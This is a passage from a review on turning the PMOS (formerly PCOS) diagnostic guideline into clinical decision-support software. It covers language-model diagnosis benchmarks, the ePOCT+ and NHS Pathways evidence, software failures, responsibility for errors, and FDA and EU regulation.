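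All five models scored at least 85% on simple chart summaries of a single disorder, so they had learned the criteria. Their performance on the clear cases improved greatly when the prompt told them to choose only one answer. But that instruction reveals that the evidence is enough to rule out all the other diagnoses, which a doctor has to work out.

In a PMOS program, the more dangerous habit would be the commercial models' preference for a single answer. An ambiguous case would be a woman who has the features of PMOS but no prolactin result, and a model with this habit would probably diagnose her with PMOS.

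The cases are artificial, and two experts reviewed only a sample of 220 for realism and validity. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, used real records instead. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, which a language model translated into English. The researchers divided each note into up to five parts, from the first symptoms to other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists decided whether the note supported a diagnosis and, if so, after which part. A third settled their disagreements.

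Presacan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the instructions. The models received information one part at a time. After each part, they could diagnose, ask for more or decline to give a diagnosis.

When the models were not told to ask questions, most of their diagnoses came before the psychiatrists considered the evidence sufficient. At the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases that called for it, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time.

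When models were given the whole note and told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Mistral 3.1 24B did so less often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Two models built for medicine, MedGemma 27B and Med42-v2 8B, did no better than the general ones.

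The exact figures call for caution because only 9% of the notes were insufficient and because GPT-5.4 sorted the models' answers, including its own, into the three actions. Its sorting matched the human labels well but not perfectly (F1 of 0.84). Psychiatrists also rely on interviews and observation, so deciding whether there is enough evidence takes judgement. The decision is simpler for PMOS. Ordinary software can check whether a prolactin result exists, so a prompt doesn't need to handle that step.

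### Negative findings against common diseases

A model can also rank a common disease above a rare one that fits the findings better. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 vignettes covering 58 diseases. Each vignette lists some findings as present and others as absent, so that together they should identify the disease, however rare.

Five models ranked the correct disease first in 31.6% to 100% of cases. The weakest made 476 errors, and in 278 of them it gave the same common diagnosis, although the patients had 45 different diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the right disease among its top three in 99.7% of the rare cases but ranked it first in only 86.3%. When the right disease came second or third, the model had ranked a more common one above it.

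Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the vignettes explicitly listed more absent findings, and fell as they listed more positive ones. If the same holds for hospital records, a program that gives a model its evidence should include normal results, such as "prolactin measured, normal", as well as abnormal ones.

Preferring a common disease isn't always a mistake in a clinic, where the starting probability of each disease also matters. DiagRare removes that factor by design and tests whether a model rules out a disease when a stated fact excludes it, as an exclusion step requires. One model scored 100%, so the test is also too easy to separate the strongest models.

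### A stopping rule outside the model

One response to premature diagnosis is to let separate software decide when the model may finish. In Zeng, Zhang and Zhang's *EviDx* (2026), a model collects evidence from the patient's record and gives each possible diagnosis a probability. When it proposes to stop, the software calculates two quantities:

```
uncertainty H = −Σ p × log2(p)
coverage    V = record sections opened / record sections available
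```

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each diagnosis. Two diagnoses at 50% each give an uncertainty (H) of 1 bit, and a split of 90% and 10% gives 0.47 bits. The model may finish only if H is low enough and V is high enough. Otherwise, the software sends it back to gather more evidence.

The gate includes coverage because a model can be confident after reading very little. But coverage counts sections opened rather than tests done, so a model would get credit for opening the laboratory section even if it contained no prolactin result. The thresholds also loosen at later steps so that the process eventually ends. Zeng and colleagues report better diagnoses on samples from three sets of published cases and exam questions. For PMOS, the gate would have to check for specific results, and its thresholds could never loosen.

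### A challenger in place of a list

Microsoft's MAI-DxO relies on argument within a panel instead of a guideline or a fixed list of alternatives. The Decoder describes the 2025 version, in which one language model plays five doctors. One tracks the likely diagnoses, another decides which tests to order, and a third, "Dr. Challenger", argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and the quality of the work.

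The challenger is meant to stop the system from fixing on an early diagnosis. In one case, a model working alone treated antibiotic toxicity as the likely cause, ordered $3,431 worth of tests and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO's questions covered exposure to toxins, and it reached the correct diagnosis.

*Science* published a study of MAI-DxO in October 2026. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or doctor starts with a short summary and must request each further finding. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park's *Better than a Doctor* (2026) reports that doctors without reference materials got 22% of the difficult cases right.

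The comparison did not include specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases this hard. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases*, also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. The panel added less on emergency cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

Models can also do well without a panel. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a separate study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

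These results are much better than Rao and colleagues' findings might suggest, partly because they measure something else. MAI-DxO is scored on whether it names the right disease, not on whether it rules out every plausible alternative, so a correct guess scores the same as a complete work-up.

In PMOS, a challenger would be most useful for suggesting causes that the routine tests don't cover. It might notice, for example, that a patient's bruising and muscle weakness suggest Cushing's syndrome. It would be a poor substitute for the routine tests, because it might mention the adrenal disorder they check for in one patient and not in the next. The panel member who watches costs might even argue against the 17-hydroxyprogesterone test for that disorder, because the result will be normal in most women. The guideline requires that test for every patient, and a panel of models that has only the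 examination findings can't replace it.

Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients.

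## Use in clinics, updating and responsibility

He and colleagues tested MAPIS only on patient records, which can't show whether clinic staff will use a program, answer its questions truthfully or follow its advice. The best evidence on these points comes from other conditions, especially from an encoded guideline for sick children.

### The ePOCT+ trial in Tanzania

ePOCT+ runs on a tablet and takes a health worker through a consultation with a sick child. Its rules come from international and Tanzanian guidelines, two earlier programs and expert panels. The program asks about symptoms and signs, requests tests when the rules call for them, and proposes diagnoses and treatments, which the health worker can reject.

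In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 20 primary care facilities to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care. Over 11 months they enrolled 44,306 consultations with children under 15. Research assistants phoned or visited the families about a week after each consultation.

| Outcome | ePOCT+ | Usual care |
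|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed at the first visit | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Clinical failure by day 7 (not cured or improved, or an unplanned hospital admission) | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Hospital admission after the first day without a referral | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Deaths by day 7 | 9 of 14,396 | 11 of 14,363 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept ePOCT+ as no worse than usual care if the data ruled out a 30% rise in the relative risk of clinical failure. The upper end of the confidence interval was a 10% rise, so ePOCT+ met this criterion. Deaths were too rare to compare.

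Health workers did not complete the program in nearly a quarter of consultations at ePOCT+ facilities, and the prescribing figures above exclude those consultations. When Tan and colleagues assumed that all of those children received an antibiotic, prescribing was still 34 percentage points lower than in usual care.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the encoded rules, because the facilities also received a blood test for inflammation, a haemoglobin test, a device for measuring blood oxygen, regular mentoring, and comparisons of their prescribing with that of other facilities. Similar programs without the full set of these additions had achieved smaller reductions or none in several countries.

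### Required questions that nobody asked

ePOCT+ contains something close to a step that can't be skipped. The health worker must enter an answer for nearly every major symptom and sign before moving to the next part of the program. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, sent observers to 450 consultations in 18 of the facilities to record what health workers actually checked. In the ePOCT+ facilities, they used the program throughout 95% of the observed consultations.

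| Symptom or sign | Answer required by ePOCT+ | Checked with ePOCT+ | Checked in usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convulsions during this illness | Yes | 33% | 7% |
| Unable to drink or breastfeed | Yes | 48% | 21% |
| Vomiting everything | Yes | 36% | 18% |
| Breathing rate, if the child has a cough | Yes | 29% | 8% |
| Upper-arm circumference, a sign of malnutrition | No | 65% | 2% |
| All 14 major symptoms and signs, on average | Mostly | 46% | 26% |

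Health workers must often have entered answers to questions they had not asked. Some of these entries were legitimate, since the program allowed estimates of temperature and breathing rate, and a clinician may reasonably assume that a child playing in the room isn't having convulsions. But the program stored these assumptions in the same form as findings. Health workers did the optional arm measurement more often than any of the required checks above it in the table, so making a check compulsory was clearly not enough to ensure that they did it.

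For a PMOS workflow, this is a strong reason to accept a blood test as done only when the laboratory result is in the record. A compulsory box labelled "thyroid disease excluded" would invite the same guessing. Questions that only a clinician can answer, such as whether hair growth worsened quickly, will remain open to guessing. A "not asked" option would at least let an honest user move on without inventing a "no".

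The observers also counted more antibiotic prescriptions than the health workers reported. In the ePOCT+ facilities, the rates were 37% and 31% respectively over the same period. A clinic that judges its program only by the data users enter may therefore overestimate how well it works.

### Results in Rwanda

Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, tested a Rwandan version in 32 health centres. Half used it from the start, and the others switched to it after five months. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations with the program and 70.5% in usual care. If every consultation that health workers did not complete in the application ended with an antibiotic, the figures would be 43% and 80%.

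The safety results are less clear than in Tanzania. In the ePOCT+ centres, 0.66% of children were admitted to hospital without a referral after the first day or, in a handful of cases, died, compared with 0.36% in the other centres (adjusted relative risk 1.88). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the ePOCT+ centres had sicker patients, because the difference was not statistically significant when they compared the other centres before and after those adopted ePOCT+. However, that comparison doesn't rule out harm, since its estimate was 1.64 (confidence interval 0.94 to 2.85). The Tanzanian trial is stronger evidence because it assigned facilities at random. Its relative risk for unreferred admissions was 1.14 (0.77 to 1.69).

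### How large the effect usually is

Most decision support changes care much less than ePOCT+ did. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Kwan and colleagues pooled 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average, though the best quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. In the 30 trials that measured clinical targets, such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 points.

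Effects were larger in children's care and where few patients had received the recommended care beforehand. Both conditions applied in Tanzania but may apply less to PMOS in a specialist clinic, where doctors already order most of the blood tests. Many of the pooled systems were reminders to do one thing, so the average effect is only a rough guide to the effect of a full diagnostic workflow.

### Checking the most serious causes first

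NHS Pathways, which call handlers use on England's 111 line and in some ambulance services, is a much larger example of ruling things out in a fixed order. Call handlers first ask about immediately life-threatening problems, such as severe breathing difficulty or heavy bleeding. If the answers rule those out, the handlers ask about less urgent possibilities. The software then recommends a level of care and a time limit, such as an ambulance now or a GP within 24 hours, but doesn't name a diagnosis.

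Call handlers don't have to be clinicians, so the software can't rely on their judgement to fill gaps. They can transfer a caller to a nurse or paramedic when the questions don't fit.

Turner and colleagues compared the first four pilot sites of the 111 service with control areas in 2013. Ambulance incidents rose by 2.9% at the pilot sites, and emergency department attendances did not change significantly. The study evaluated the whole service, so the software may not have caused the rise. But a program that sends help unless it can rule out danger will send some ambulances to people who don't need them.

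### Overriding and over-trusting the program

Clinicians in Rwanda rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses that ePOCT+ proposed. They seldom rejected an antibiotic that it recommended, but they added about a quarter of all prescribed antibiotics themselves. Kulinkina and colleagues think these additions were too common to reflect only special cases. The clinicians apparently found it easier to add a treatment against the program's advice than to withhold one it recommended.

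Override rates are much higher for pop-up warnings. In a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors could respond the same way to a PMOS program that interrupted them with each missing test. Showing all the missing tests together, with one button to order them, would probably work better.

The opposite mistake is automation bias, which means relying too much on a computer's suggestions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review found that wrong advice from decision support made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did. Users may follow a bad suggestion, or they may overlook something because the program didn't flag it. A doctor diagnosing PMOS might accept "confirmed" although the program misread a note, or might not consider Cushing's syndrome because it wasn't on the list. Requiring a clinician to complete the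 "other causes" entry helps prevent the second error only if the clinician thinks about it.

### More tests and more referrals

Required steps increase testing when clinicians had been skipping tests. In Rwanda, the share of children with fever who had a malaria test rose from 65% to 81%. ePOCT+ also increased the share of children with a recorded severe diagnosis from under 1% to 12% or 13%, and the share with recorded anaemia from zero to about 8%. Health workers using it recommended referral for 6.6% of children, compared with 2.8% in usual care. Yet fewer than 15% of the children they referred were in hospital within a week, either because their families did not go or because the hospital did not admit them, which limits the benefit of detecting more disease.

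The five PMOS case reports described by Joham and colleagues suggest how much extra testing a strict workflow might cause. For the three women whose doctors diagnosed PMOS, the published accounts mention six of the 12 routine exclusion tests, so the program would have requested up to six more. The extra tests would also produce false alarms, and a trial of a PMOS workflow should count both these and the other conditions it detects.

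### The change from PCOS to PMOS

An encoding can become wrong after release even if nobody changes it. The renaming of PCOS is a mild example, because the criteria stayed the same. MCHRI reports that, during the three-year transition, the organisations behind the change want to add the new name to SNOMED CT, a code system widely used in health records, and have approached the WHO about its disease classification. They are also approaching journals and search databases.

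These changes will reach different systems at different times. A code can keep its number while its label changes, or a new code can replace it.

| Part of the system | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Value set for the diagnosis | A hospital starts using a new code, and the rule finds only the old one | Keep old and new codes together, and review the set at every code release |
| Code labels | A rule that matches the words "polycystic ovary syndrome" stops finding new diagnoses | Match the code itself |
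| Diagnosis list | One woman appears to have two conditions, PCOS and PMOS | Treat both entries as one condition |
| Search of free-text notes | The search misses notes that use only the new name | Search for both full names and both abbreviations |
| Search for new research | The team misses new articles, while "PMOS" alone also finds articles about a type of transistor | Search for both full names |
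| Prompts for a language model | A model trained before May 2026 doesn't recognise the new abbreviation | Define both names in the prompt |
| Messages to other software | Another program waits for "PCOS confirmed" and ignores "PMOS confirmed" | Change the sender and receiver together |

A team can test most of this by running the program on the same patient records twice, once with each name. Since the criteria are unchanged, any difference in the results is an error.

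### Preparing for the 2028 guideline

The next edition of the guideline may change the criteria as well as the name. In 2023, for example, the panel accepted AMH as an alternative to ultrasound. A program still running the 2018 rules would ignore a raised AMH level and request an ultrasound.

If the encoding links every rule to its source passage, the team can compare the old and new editions of the guideline, list the passages that changed and review the rules that depend on them. The team then reruns all the old test cases. Some verdicts should change, and a clinician should check that each change follows from the new text.

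Some patients will also be assessed under more than one edition of the guideline. A girl who had her first period in 2022 and is now "at risk" should be reassessed in 2030, after the new edition appears. The program should store her original measurements, such as the hair score and follicle count, and the guideline edition used for each result. If it stored only "hirsutism present", nobody could apply a new threshold to her old score. The panel should decide whether to review women diagnosed under the old criteria, since that is a medical question.

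Guideline developers have begun to publish "living" guidelines, which they update as evidence arrives instead of revising everything every few years. Keeping up with these guidelines would require frequent changes to the encoding, and Altammami and colleagues describe manual encoding as error-prone and say it takes months. None of the 47 studies they reviewed demonstrated a validated system that connected the search for new evidence to the finished encoding in a working guideline programme.

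### Silent failures

Some of the best-documented failures of decision support came from small changes elsewhere in the software. Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

- An alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code.
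- Reminders to screen children for lead poisoning stopped after someone accidentally edited the rule.
- A software upgrade set off many false alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug classification caused an alert to suggest aspirin-like drugs for patients already taking one.

They also surveyed doctors in charge of information systems at other institutions. Of the 29 who replied, 93% had experienced at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds had at least one a year. Doctors who had noticed such problems may have been more likely to reply.

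A coding error can also give a wrong number. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and GPs in the UK used it to decide whom to offer statins. In 2016, the UK's medicines and devices regulator announced that the version in SystmOne, a widely used GP record system, had miscalculated the risk for some patients. The supplier, TPP, had matched some record codes to the wrong risk factors, and the errors affected assessments going back to 2009. Some scores were too high and others too low, so patients may have taken statins needlessly or gone without them. The published formula was sound, so checking it against the research would not have found the fault.

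The amiodarone alert failed silently because the program treated a missing drug code as proof that the patient didn't take the drug. When an exclusion step requires evidence, a missing code is easier to notice. If a laboratory changed its prolactin code, the PMOS program would mark every new patient's prolactin as "not tested" and confirm the diagnosis in nobody, so doctors would soon complain. The red-flag check could still fail silently, because the program would not receive a very high testosterone result if the code for that test were lost.

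A clinic should count how often the system returns each status and raises each red flag every week, and investigate sudden changes. After every update, it should also run a few invented patients through the live system, including one whose testosterone is high enough to trigger the warning. Language models need the same checks, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name.

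### A repair log

Ge and colleagues published a rare account of repairing an encoded guideline after its release. Their GuideTree system checks medical records against a fixed tree of questions. They traced 42 failures in its reviews of chronic disease cases to a cause.

| Cause | Failures | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not open the document with the evidence | 18 | 67% |
| A single check was not capable enough | 9 | 56% |
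| Medical terms or codes did not match | 6 | 60% |
| The tree had the wrong structure or order | 4 | 25% |
| The policy itself was ambiguous | 5 | 0% |
| All causes | 42 | 52% |

The 60% can't be exact, because no whole number of cases out of six gives that figure. Four of six would fit the overall total of 22 repairs.

For each failure, the team finds the check that went wrong, makes the smallest patch that could fix it and reruns a fixed set of old cases. The system accepts low-risk patches automatically if they pass, and people review the rest. The system automatically accepted 78% of the patches for missed documents, but none of the patches to the tree's structure. Each release has a version number and a list of changes.

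The repairs raised F1 by 1.5 points. Ge and colleagues measured this on the same cases they used to decide which repairs to accept, so the gain on new patients may be smaller. The log also covers only one type of review and only failures that someone noticed.

Ambiguous policy accounted for 12% of the failures, and software changes fixed none of those. Ge and colleagues pass these cases to people for clarification. For PMOS, this would mean asking the guideline panel whether one raised testosterone result is enough. No patch to the exclusion step should go live automatically, even if it looks low-risk, because a change that lets the program find more "normal" results could also remove a safeguard.

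### Who answers for an error

Four parties can each cause a wrong diagnosis, and the evidence needed to tell them apart has to exist before anything goes wrong.

| Party | What it controls | Example of an error in PMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline body | The meaning of the text | The panel doesn't specify whether one raised testosterone result is enough |
| Software maker | The encoding, the choice of language model and the updates | The program counts a missing prolactin result as normal |
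| Hospital or clinic | Local codes and units, the installed version and staff training | Nobody adds the laboratory's new prolactin code |
| Clinician | The findings entered, any override and the final diagnosis | A doctor enters "no rapid worsening" without asking |

The software maker was responsible for the QRISK2 error, since the formula was correct and GPs could not see how the program read their codes. Responsibility is less clear when a maker chooses one reading of an ambiguous sentence in a guideline. If it documented the choice and the hospital accepted it, both knew about the risk, but if it hid the choice in the code, only the maker could have prevented the error. The supplier of a general language model has less control over how a diagnostic product uses the model's answers than the company that builds the product, so that company has to test the two together.

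Guideline bodies could reduce the disputes by publishing an official computable version, as the WHO does for some of its guidelines. They would then have to maintain it and correct its mistakes. In England, the NHS owns both the software and the clinical content of NHS Pathways, so it is clear who must fix a bad question. An independent group hosted by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges oversees the safety of its triage.

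Laws often leave the final decision to the clinician. That is fair only if the clinician can see what the program relied on and has time to check it. For example, a doctor with ten minutes per patient can check four blood results, but not a model's reading of 100 documents.

### The US position

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

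1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The third criterion matters most for a program that names a diagnosis. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that, under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed this criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from 6 January. It still treats a specific diagnostic output as failing the criterion, but the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements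 if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

In one FDA example that closely resembles the PMOS workflow, software gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may name a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", provided that the clinician reviews and finalises it. An exclusion step is one way to establish that the alternatives are highly improbable, although the FDA sets no figure for this.

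| Design choice in a PMOS program | Likely position under the FDA guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists the remaining diagnoses and suggests tests | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Names PMOS after ruling out the alternatives | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules, if the other criteria are met |
| Names PMOS while prolactin is "not tested" | Outside the example, because an alternative is still open |
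| Reads the radiologist's written ultrasound report | Allowed as medical information |
| Counts follicles on the ultrasound image itself | A device |
| Gives the result directly to the patient | A device |
| Hides missing results or the reasons for its verdict | A device, because the clinician can't review the basis |

The fourth criterion also affects screen design. The FDA recommends showing missing or unexpected data, identifying the guideline by date or version, and explaining in plain language how the software works and how its makers tested it. The four status values already supply much of this. A program that uses a language model would also have to explain what the model does and how well it performed. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician has too little time to check it. A sepsis or stroke alarm therefore differs from a PMOS red flag that advises a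 specialist referral.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Makers and doctors can still be sued over software that is not regulated as a device.

### The EU position

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the second of four main risk levels. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker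 before the product goes on sale.

A commercial PMOS program would therefore need this assessment whether it named the diagnosis or only listed likely diagnoses for the doctor. The maker would have to justify the program's class based on the worst plausible mistake, such as missing an androgen-producing tumour. Hospitals may build and use their own devices under lighter rules if they meet certain conditions, including that no suitable equivalent is on the market. They can't pass the device on to another organisation.

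The AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, which covers AI software in class IIa or above. Its maker has to manage risks, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias.

Whether a PMOS program counts as AI under the Act depends on its design. One that uses a language model to read notes clearly does. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, which seems to describe a simple rule engine. But it includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. A diagnostic program may therefore still fall under the Act even if people wrote every rule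 by hand.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

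The two laws overlap, since both require risk management and technical documentation. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's own law gives equivalent protection. The device rules may also change, as the Commission proposed a reform in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps that proposal.

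Compensation for harm falls under separate rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable for defects introduced by its later updates as well as those present at release. If an update made a program record an untested cause as "excluded", the maker could be liable for a resulting misdiagnosis years after the sale.
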